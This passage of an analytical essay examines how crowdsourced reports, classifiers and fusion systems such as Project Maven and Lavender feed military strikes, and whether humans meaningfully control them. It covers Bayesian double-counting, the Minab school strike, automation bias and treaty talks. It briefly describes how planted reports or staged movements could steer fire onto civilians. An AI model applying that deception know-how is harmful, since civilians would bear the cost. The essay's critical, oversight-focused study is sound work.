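The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Britain holds that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, considered whether the attacker could reasonably believe, on the information available, that the target was military. Both standards leave room for honest mistakes, but neither helps an officer who felt no doubt only because nobody had checked, since it is hard to call a belief reasonable if one click would have undermined it.

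The duty to verify falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The approving officer clearly decided on this one. Whether the duty also covers the operator depends on how much power the job involved. The officer received no link to the reports, so the operator was the last person who could judge whether they were any good. Someone who makes that judgment is helping to plan the attack, whatever the job description says. An operator who relays everything to an officer who then reads the reports is probably not. Rank doesn't settle the question either. Switzerland originally accepted these duties only for commanders of battalions and larger units, but it withdrew that reservation in 2005.

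Article 57 probably does not apply personally to the engineers who decided that three reports were enough to forward a site, because they planned a system rather than an attack. But in 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. In a crowdsourced chain, that means assigning a named person to check how old the reports are and whether they come from different witnesses.

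### What five reports are worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance that a claim is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 20 per cent. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

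The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All the inputs below are illustrative because no army has published such figures for a real chain.

The claim is that soldiers are using the cultural centre as a barracks. Suppose that soldiers occupy one in five buildings of this kind in the area, so the odds before any report are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a villager will send a report like the woman's 60 per cent of the time if soldiers are there, and 10 per cent of the time, through error or malice, if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6. Her report multiplies the odds by this ratio, which makes them 6 to 4. The probability that soldiers are there is therefore 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 60 per cent.

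If the four neighbours had each seen the soldiers for themselves, each of their reports would also have multiplied the odds by 6. The odds would then have been ¼ × 6⁵, or 1,944 to 1, a probability of 99.95 per cent.

That multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that, whether or not soldiers are present, one person's report does not make another's more likely. The neighbours had copied the woman's post. They would have done the same if she had mistaken a party of workmen for soldiers, so their reports were about equally likely either way. Their likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the probability stays at about 60 per cent. A copy may be weak evidence, because people tend not to repeat something they know to be false. If each copy multiplied the odds by 1.2, the four together would raise the probability to only 76 per cent.

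Suppose the classifier, which examines the photograph next, finds military trucks at 90 per cent of the buildings that soldiers are using and wrongly finds them at 30 per cent of the others because farm lorries are common. A detection then has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Evidence, and how the army counts it | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One sighting | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
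| Five independent sightings | 1,944 to 1 | 99.95% |
| One sighting and the classifier | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Five independent sightings and the classifier | 5,832 to 1 | 99.98% |

If the army treats the reports as independent, it will expect to be wrong about one such site in 5,800, when it should expect to be wrong about more than one in six. The classifier's labels on the two lorries should not count as independent evidence either, because they came from one photograph of two similar vehicles. Anything that misled the classifier about one lorry probably misled it about the other.

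These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If each independent report multiplied the odds by 4 or by 10 instead of 6, one sighting would give a probability of 50 or 71 per cent. Counting that sighting as five independent reports would still give more than 99 per cent, so almost all of the apparent certainty comes from the repeated counting.

Even 82 per cent is too high, because the calculation treats a sighting from Monday as if it described Tuesday. If half the units in the area move on overnight, the 60 per cent falls to 30 by morning, and the classifier raises it to only 56. By the same steps, five genuine eyewitnesses on Monday evening would give 75 per cent, which is less than one eyewitness on Tuesday morning would give.

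Watching the building for longer would have helped. Suppose that a crew watching a barracks with thirty soldiers would see some of them within half an hour four times out of five, and that a crew watching an unoccupied building for as long would wrongly think it saw soldiers one time in fifty. If the crew had watched for half an hour and seen none, the probability that the building was a barracks would have fallen from 56 per cent to about 21 per cent, roughly where it was before anyone sent a report. The crew actually watched for several minutes and saw no soldiers, which was already weak evidence that the building was not a barracks.

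None of these figures shows whether civilians are inside. Soldiers and displaced families can share a building, so even an officer who was 99.98 per cent sure that soldiers were inside would have to estimate how many civilians the attack might kill. The officer's one-line summary contained nothing that would help with this estimate.

### How the evidence goes wrong, and where it shows

People often copy reports in emergencies, usually innocently. Griselda's founder, Dmytro Shamrai, told Lebedeva that someone stuck on a roof in the Kakhovka flood would get all their friends to write to the police, the ambulance service and every chat they could find. Copies tend to arrive soon after a public post and repeat its phrases and mistakes. Some come from phones too far away for the sender to have seen anything. Software can group such reports and count each group once, although it will sometimes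 merge reports from two separate witnesses who used the same words. Photographs taken from different angles are much better evidence that two people were there.

To find a stale sighting, an investigator needs to know when the reporter saw something, when they sent the report and when the officer approved the attack. Many forms record only when the report was sent, so a copied report makes an old sighting look recent. The latest report on the cultural centre was from 20:50, but it described what the woman had seen at 17:10.

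Planted reports are harder to detect. Shamrai gives no examples of the Russian attempts to direct fire at civilian targets, but the motive is obvious, since a strike on civilians discredits the army that carried it out. Planting also makes honest reports weaker evidence. If enemy agents raised the chance of a report about an empty building from 10 to 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and one report would raise the probability to only 27 per cent. Signs of planting include a burst of reports from new accounts, photographs that have already appeared elsewhere, and a site with no earlier military activity. None of these would reveal a trick in which soldiers carry boxes in at the front of a school, let the neighbours see them, and leave by the back. Every report would then be honest and independent, and only a fresh look at the building could expose the deception.

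The classifier's score of 0.84 for one of the lorries means an 84 per cent chance that it was military only if engineers have checked many vehicles with similar scores and found that about 84 per cent were military. Those vehicles must come from similar countryside, because a classifier tested where there are no farm lorries will seem more accurate than it is. An investigator should ask for these test results, and if nobody has any, the officer had no good reason to rely on the score.

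A classifier also stops being an independent check if it receives the reports it is meant to confirm. A designer might let it label vehicles more readily at reported sites because such sites are more likely to be military. Suppose this raised its hit rate from 90 to 95 per cent and its false alarm rate from 30 to 80 per cent. Its label would then raise the probability only from 60 to 64 per cent, although the screen would still show "vehicles confirmed". An investigator can test for this by running the same software on the same photograph without the reports. The classifier in the cultural centre case received only the photograph, so it did not have this fault. But the woman had reported two trucks and the photograph showed two lorries, which made the match look better than it was.

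### What DELTA's 70 per cent measures

Ukraine's defence minister gave a figure of 70 per cent for the accuracy of DELTA's AI, which applies to what Euromaidan Press called "unique equipment units". "Unique" presumably means that a tank counts once even if it appears in a thousand frames of video. "Accurate" could mean two different things.

An advertised figure of 70 per cent could mean that the software finds 70 per cent of the military equipment in view. Suppose 100 army vehicles and 900 civilian ones use a road. The software would find 70 of the army vehicles, but the figure doesn't show how many civilian vehicles it would wrongly mark as military. If it wrongly marked 2 per cent of them, it would add 18 false targets, and about 80 per cent of its marks would be right. If it wrongly marked 30 per cent, it would add 270 false targets, and only about one mark in five would be right.

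The minister could also have meant that 70 per cent of the software's marks are correct. In that case the number of vehicles it misses is unknown, and the figure depends on where the test took place. Most vehicles near a trench line are military, so a mark there is usually right. The same software would be right less often in a village where most vehicles are tractors.

On either reading, the figure measures equipment recognition, not whether soldiers are using the building next to a truck or whether children are inside. It may not apply after dark, because the ministry was still working on night-time detection.

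American figures are a little more informative because they compare software with people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has presumably improved since then, and it can review more imagery than people can, but a label from software with that record should not have counted as confirmation by itself.

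### Project Maven in Somalia

Field evidence about civilian harm comes mainly from the American military's use of AI. Published accounts of the Somali air campaign and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, describe drone video, satellite images and military databases, but none mentions reports from civilians' phones. They are still useful evidence about classifiers, fusion systems and old data.

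Project Maven began by training software to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Palantir, a data company, later built the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources on one screen. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept, compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after the software reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. That date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The last row of the table is based on the counts in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

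| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is also small enough that, with so few strikes, it could be chance.

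The comparison cannot separate the effect of Maven from that of changes in policy. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab, whereas previously the person had to threaten the United States. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. The looser rules applied for only about nine months of the earlier period but for most or all of the later one, which alone could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike.

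The records are limited too, because Airwars depends on local and media reports, often from places that outsiders cannot visit. It grades these reports by quality. *US Forces in Somalia*, Airwars' archived summary of the whole campaign, counts 91 to 167 civilian deaths in incidents with two or more credible sources or American confirmation, and another 89 to 98 in incidents with a single source. Better local reporting after 2017 would have raised the count even if the actual number of deaths had not changed.

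The investigation's main limitation is that nobody outside the US government knows which strikes used Maven. It acknowledges that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible", and mainly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is sound, but the investigation does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. A stronger design would compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the data to do this.

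Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

### The vehicle at Barisha

A 2019 strike in Syria shows how detection can lead to a mistake. On the night US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, a farm labourer called Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was on the compound, about 300 metres away. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid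 Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* repeats the account but relies on the same article, so it is not independent confirmation.

If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of detection. But the commander needed to know who was in the vehicle and whether they were a threat, and a program that only finds vehicles cannot determine that. More sensitive detection can even increase the danger to civilians, because it brings more of them to the attention of soldiers who have little time to find out who they are.

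### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, reported 168 children and 14 adults dead.

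The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that the watchtowers were gone and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. A fence had separated it from the base since at least 2016. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target when the data went to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

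The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but Erfan summarises what officials told Bloomberg in September. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody responsible for that work reviewed the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to do vetting in minutes that had once taken hours. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

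Erfan's headline blames AI, but that summary also lists flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people working from outdated information, who would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new images with old ones. The error did start with people, years before the strike. Reliance on Maven probably mattered too, because staff who thought the software was checking the age of the data had less reason to check it themselves. No public finding shows that the software chose the school or misread a picture of it.

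A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had targeted the school building itself, and rejected the explanation that missiles aimed at the base had hit it by accident. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The officials' account is compatible with the conclusion that the school was the target, because if the database listed it as a military building, the missiles could have hit exactly what the planners aimed at. That does not settle whether anyone is guilty of a crime.

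On the public evidence, the United States very probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The site had been on file for years, and commercial images from 2018 showed a playground. Planners could have left a fixed building off the first day's list until somebody had looked at a recent picture. A defender of the strike could say that surprise mattered and that planners had only days to prepare an extensive assault, but the United States had largely caused that shortage of time by choosing the date and the number of targets.

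Minab also shows the fault in the Bayes calculation on a larger scale. An old entry can pass through an intelligence agency, a headquarters and a software system, and look better supported after each one. If all three rely on the same entry, they count as one source.

### The case that AI makes strikes more accurate

Supporters of AI targeting have a reasonable case, though little of it rests on published data. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures in the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes. The better arguments concern what such software can do in principle. People get tired, miss vehicles and forget old notes, while a program can compare every site on a target list with last week's satellite image a thousand times a day without skipping one. Such a comparison would very likely have revealed the playground at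 Minab. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target.

The same is true of the cultural centre. Software could have detected that four reports repeated a post, that every sighting was at least sixteen hours old and that the lorries in the photograph were flatbeds. It could have shown the operator that the evidence was one old sighting and an uncertain picture. Most of the faults in that chain came from what its designers chose to count and display, and the designers could easily have corrected them.

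Armies can use the time AI saves to check each target or to attack more targets. In Somalia the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, so civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent for the total to stay the same.

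## Testing whether a human being controlled the strike

Three people could have stopped the attack on the cultural centre that Tuesday morning. The operator could have declined to forward the site, the officer could have refused approval, and the crew could have held fire. All three acted deliberately, so humans were certainly "in the loop". But this is weak evidence that they controlled the strike, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is also in the loop.

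Many governments and campaigners ask for meaningful human control instead. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gives the most useful definition for strikes that involve many people and systems.

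### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza and apply it to processes that run through many people and machines. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons against the action. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while a stranger outside needs help sees the reason to go but cannot act on it, so on this theory he is not responsible for staying inside.

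Their tracking condition says that a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It has to get the relevant facts right and behave differently when they change. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you watch a player win the Wimbledon final on television, unaware that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's match. The same player then wins this year too. Your belief that he won this year is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so you did not know it. Likewise, a method for detecting children at a target has to report them when they are there and not when they aren't. They accept that software that deals in probabilities can pass if it is reliable enough for the purpose, but they don't say how reliable that is.

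Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be present when the strike happens. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

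The test requires the same person to understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody does both. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

The account is permissive in other ways. It does not require a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. It also does not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers is in control of it, and is culpable because of that control.

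### Applying both conditions to the cultural centre

We can test tracking by changing one fact about the village and asking whether the chain would have acted differently. The crew fired at 10:15 although the soldiers had left the hall, and would have fired at the same time if the soldiers had stayed overnight. The officer read "five civilian sources" when one villager had seen the soldiers, and would have read the same words if five had. Two farm lorries produced the same line about vehicles as real army trucks would have.

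So the chain responded to the number of accounts and the look of the vehicles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program with the same fault. It seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it gave good results until someone tested it on a picture of a husky in the snow.

The chain did track some reasons not to strike. If children had run out of the door while the crew was watching, the crew would presumably have held fire, and a school on the map would probably have made the officer hesitate. Tracking comes in degrees, and this chain responded to civilians only if they were visible in the last few minutes or marked on a map. It also failed to track the reasons of its own users, since nobody in the chain wanted to hit displaced families.

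Tracing depends on what people understood, which the facts of the case only partly establish. The table is based on the assumptions that the engineers expected officers to check the reports and that the officer thought "sources" meant eyewitnesses.

| Person | Did they understand what the system could do? | Did they see that they might have to answer for the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| First reporter | No. She did not know how the army counted or checked reports | Perhaps, for the truth of her own report |
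| Four other reporters | No. They did not know that copies would count as separate sources | Probably not. They thought they were helping |
| Labellers | No | No. They did not know what the classifier was for |
| Engineers | Largely. They knew the three-report rule and the classifier's test results | No. They thought checking was the officer's job |
| Operator | Partly. The reports were one click away, but the screen showed no error rates | No. The operator thought the officer decided |
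| Approving officer | No. The officer took five accounts for five witnesses | Yes |
| Drone crew | No. They had coordinates and the word "barracks" | Partly. They knew they were firing but thought others had verified the target |

The table leaves out the classifier and the fusion system, so every row has a human being in it, but no row has a full yes in both columns. The engineers and the officer, who may never have met, come closest.

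A defender of the account might read "in the position to understand" strictly, and the paper supports that reading because it calls for people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. An officer who has no reason to suspect that "five sources" means one witness is not in that position merely because they could have called someone to ask. One could object that the condition requires less than this, and that perhaps both the operator and the officer meet it, since the operator could have clicked and the officer could have asked.

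On the paper's account, the officer should also check the system before relying on it. Its example is an airline pilot, who should check before take-off whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he doesn't check and the systems then stop him from doing it, his responsibility traces back to that omission. Designers must not make the check unduly difficult. An officer who accepts one-line summaries for months without asking how the software counts sources resembles the careless pilot. The engineers who removed the link to the reports made the officer's check harder than it needed to be.

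### A checklist for each reviewer

Neither condition is easy to apply when someone is working through a queue of targets. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control: trained operators with clear information, a real chance to intervene in time, a well-tested and predictable system, and a framework for accountability. The checklist below turns these elements and the two philosophical conditions into questions about a particular person's control over a particular strike.

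| What the reviewer needs | Question to ask | Answer in the cultural centre case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Could they have taken longer without losing the target or endangering anyone? | Yes, all three. The building was not going anywhere |
| Information | Could they see the original evidence and its age? | The operator could, with one click. The officer and crew could not |
| Authority to refuse | Could they say no without permission, and without suffering for it? | In law, yes. In practice it depends on how their superiors had treated earlier refusals |
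| Knowledge of error rates | Did they know how often the labels and the "likely barracks" flag were wrong in villages like this one? | No |
| Feedback on results | Did they learn what their earlier decisions had led to? | Nothing in the chain sent results back to the operator |

Feedback deserves more attention than it usually gets. An operator who has forwarded two hundred sites and heard nothing back will probably conclude that the flags are reliable, even without learning whether any of them were correct. A weekly list of the sites that turned out to be empty would correct this with little effort.

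An operator may also have the authority to refuse on paper but not in practice. Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) is mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, but its warning also applies to strikes. Longo warns that oversight rules tend to reach the operator as prompts to confirm, so the operator remains formally responsible but has no practical way to interrupt. Blame then falls on whoever sat nearest the system, which Longo calls the "moral crumple zone".

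An army can test whether its operators catch false targets by slipping 100 sites it knows to be false into the queue and counting how many they reject. A safeguard would stop these sites before they reach a crew. Suppose the operators reject 40 of them, and 18 per cent of the other sites in the queue are also false. If they reject those false sites at the same rate and never reject a good one, their review reduces the share of false targets from 18 per cent to about 12. If they reject none of the 100, the review only adds a delay of twelve seconds. A low rejection rate on the other sites would not show that the review is ineffective, because the software might be sending the operators very few false ones.

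### Five minutes or a few seconds

Griselda is one of the few fusion systems with published workload figures. If its two-operator shifts ran around the clock in 2023, the operators had a combined 20,160 minutes a week (2 × 168 × 60) for about 4,000 targets, or about five minutes per target. Yet Griselda's founder, Shamrai, told Lebedeva that the process often takes a few seconds.

The operators had at most five minutes per target on average, and that included time spent on reports they rejected. If they rejected three reports for each one they passed on, they had about 75 seconds per report. Reports also come in bursts. If half the targets arrived in the busiest fifth of the week, the operators had about two minutes for each of those, even without counting rejections.

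Still, none of these figures is close to a few seconds. At ten seconds each, 4,000 decisions would take about 11 hours, or 3 per cent of the 336 hours the operators worked. So a shortage of time does not explain the quick decisions, at least in an average week. Perhaps the operators spent most of their hours rejecting reports and collecting other data about a place, and made only the final choice in a few seconds. Shamrai's description is compatible with that.

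A quick decision isn't necessarily careless. If a report of a tank arrives with a fresh drone photograph of the same tank, three seconds may be enough. It would be more worrying if operators spent no longer on doubtful sites than on obvious ones. An investigator with Griselda's logs could compare the time spent on tanks in fields with the time spent on schools, houses and cultural centres. If operators typically spend seven seconds on each, they are probably not weighing the difference.

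### Experiments on deference to machines

Time and information help only if people use them to disagree with the machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If operators follow the same pattern, a few hours of training could leave them near the worst point on the curve, where they trust the software but don't know when to stop trusting it.

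*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, most participants changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, the level expected from guessing.

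That experiment probably exaggerates the danger for trained staff. The participants were civilians who had seen a picture for an instant and had only their memory of it to rely on. A 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues found a milder result. Twenty-eight pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

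There is less evidence from soldiers. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans. The study measured the cadets' preferences, and people who dislike taking orders from a machine may still follow its advice when they are tired.

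The best evidence about soldiers may come from an accident in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. They were fully trained and had authority to refuse, but they had too little time and didn't know enough about how the system could go wrong. The drone crew at the cultural centre had more time but knew no more about their system's errors.

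None of these studies reproduces a crowdsourced chain, in which the operator sees a label and a count of human witnesses together. A psychologist might expect the count to make deference worse, since five people and a computer all seem to agree. An army could quickly test this by showing its operators the same site with and without the count.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of brief human review in war concerns an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred, found the software about 90 per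 cent accurate and approved its wide use. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal requirements.

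Both accounts could be partly true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Some reviews were probably as short as the officers said, since several insiders gave similar accounts of their own work and the military's denial contains no figures on review times. Nobody outside the military can tell how many reviews were that short or how many strikes resulted from them.

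If the officers described the procedure correctly, it involved checking that the target was male. This catches one kind of error, because a woman on a list of fighters is almost certainly there by mistake. It misses men who are listed wrongly, such as a man who shares a fighter's name or now uses a phone that once belonged to a fighter. If the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women, the check removes 10 errors and leaves 90 among the remaining 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9.

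The officers in Gaza who reviewed Lavender's targets and the operator at the cultural centre both confirmed something easy to see rather than the fact that mattered. Lavender is not a crowdsourced chain, however, since the published accounts do not describe it as drawing on sightings volunteered by civilians.

### When hits earn points

A reviewer can have all five items on the checklist and still lean towards firing. Ukraine's ePoints programme rewards confirmed hits, so a drone crew that watches a building for half an hour and decides not to fire earns no points for that decision.

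Suppose a crew regards a mistaken strike as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. Firing is then worthwhile only if the crew is at least 95 per cent sure, since 0.95 × 1 equals 0.05 × 19. If points double the value of a correct hit, the threshold falls to 19 ÷ 21, or about 90 per cent. If the crew also expects half of all mistakes to go unnoticed and counts only the rest, it falls to 9.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 83 per cent. The threshold could fall in this way without anyone in the crew being cynical or doing the calculation.

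This argument is about incentives, and Ukraine has not released data showing whether crews behave this way. Many crews surely care far more about not killing civilians than about points. Rewards may improve some decisions, because units that need video proof of a hit have a reason to look closely at the target. But the ministry could remove much of the risk by giving no points for buildings that civilians normally use, having someone outside the unit confirm hits, and crediting crews for strikes they justifiably call off.

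### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues, who write from an Australian military perspective, want commanders to treat autonomous machines similarly to subordinates under mission command, which many Western armies say they follow. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and sets limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They call applying this approach to machines meaningful human command. They think the debate about control starts in the wrong place because meaningful human control treats the human as a supervisor who watches a machine and can step in at any moment. They argue that such supervision wastes the machine's speed, depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and doesn't match how armies work. On responsibility gaps, they hold that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so there is always a chain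 of responsibility.

Their worked example is an unmanned ambulance that has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and instructs the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only practical way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message fails in a dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour on learning of it.

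They are right that a human need not control each act, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree, so the two papers are less opposed than the slogans suggest. Good command would also have helped at the cultural centre. The crew received only coordinates and a one-word description of the target. If the officer had told them, "We want to destroy a company of soldiers that slept here last night; hold fire if you see no sign of them," they would have known that the washing and the closed door mattered.

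But the ambulance's detour is easier to justify than a strike. The commander could still call the vehicle back when the message got through, and the detour served the person it was carrying. Approval for a strike is worthless if it arrives after the missile has hit a hall full of families. A strike system that loses contact at the limit of its orders should therefore stop rather than continue as the ambulance did.

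In the cultural centre case, humans made decisions at every stage, but no one both understood how the evidence had been put together and knew that the decision was theirs. The claim that a chain of responsibility is always present therefore also misses the difficulty. Hepworth and colleagues require commanders to understand what a machine can do before giving it a mission, and they want realistic training to teach them this. That requirement is very close to the first half of tracing. Command can replace control of each act only if the commander knows enough to set sensible limits, such as forbidding an attack on a civilian building unless someone has seen soldiers there within the past two hours.

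### What law and policy require

No treaty in force requires meaningful human control by name, and Liu and Xu note that the concept is not part of existing IHL. But existing law has a similar effect, because the duties to verify a target and weigh the harm to civilians fall on people, who can't perform them by approving a line of text they can't judge.

American policy also avoids the phrase. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The chain at the cultural centre would fall outside that definition, because an officer approved the target and a crew fired. The directive's stricter review for many autonomous weapons would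 not apply, although this strike, with its twelve-second glance and one-line summary, may have involved less human judgment than some uses of an autonomous weapon.

International talks on the same kind of weapon take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. By March 2026, according to ThePrint, the draft text before the convention's expert group proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaigners' statement to the group, welcomed a line in the draft saying that accountability cannot pass to machines. The group finished its work in September with a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls that report "significantly watered down", although a record number of States now supported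 negotiating binding rules.

A review conference in Geneva in November had to make the decision. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. During the week, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on States to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028, but by two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

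Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the same outcome. States will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. Since any member can block a decision, Russia or the United States could still prevent the accord from becoming binding.

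Even the treaty that campaigners wanted might not have covered the strike on the cultural centre. It was meant for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, and here a human did both, but with poor information. A State that wants to cover such strikes can write the checklist into its own targeting orders without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

### Records that could prove control

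After a strike, everyone in the chain has a reason to remember having looked carefully. Records made at the time are the only good way to check whether they did, and the army has to decide before anything goes wrong that it will keep them.

The source trail should link the line the officer read to every report and image behind it, and give the time of each sighting and the time each report arrived. It should mark reports that may be copies of others, and record which version of the classifier labelled the image and the scores it gave. To protect reporters, the trail can replace names with the random numbers described earlier. An investigator could then see within minutes that the "five civilian sources" all came from one woman at ten past five.

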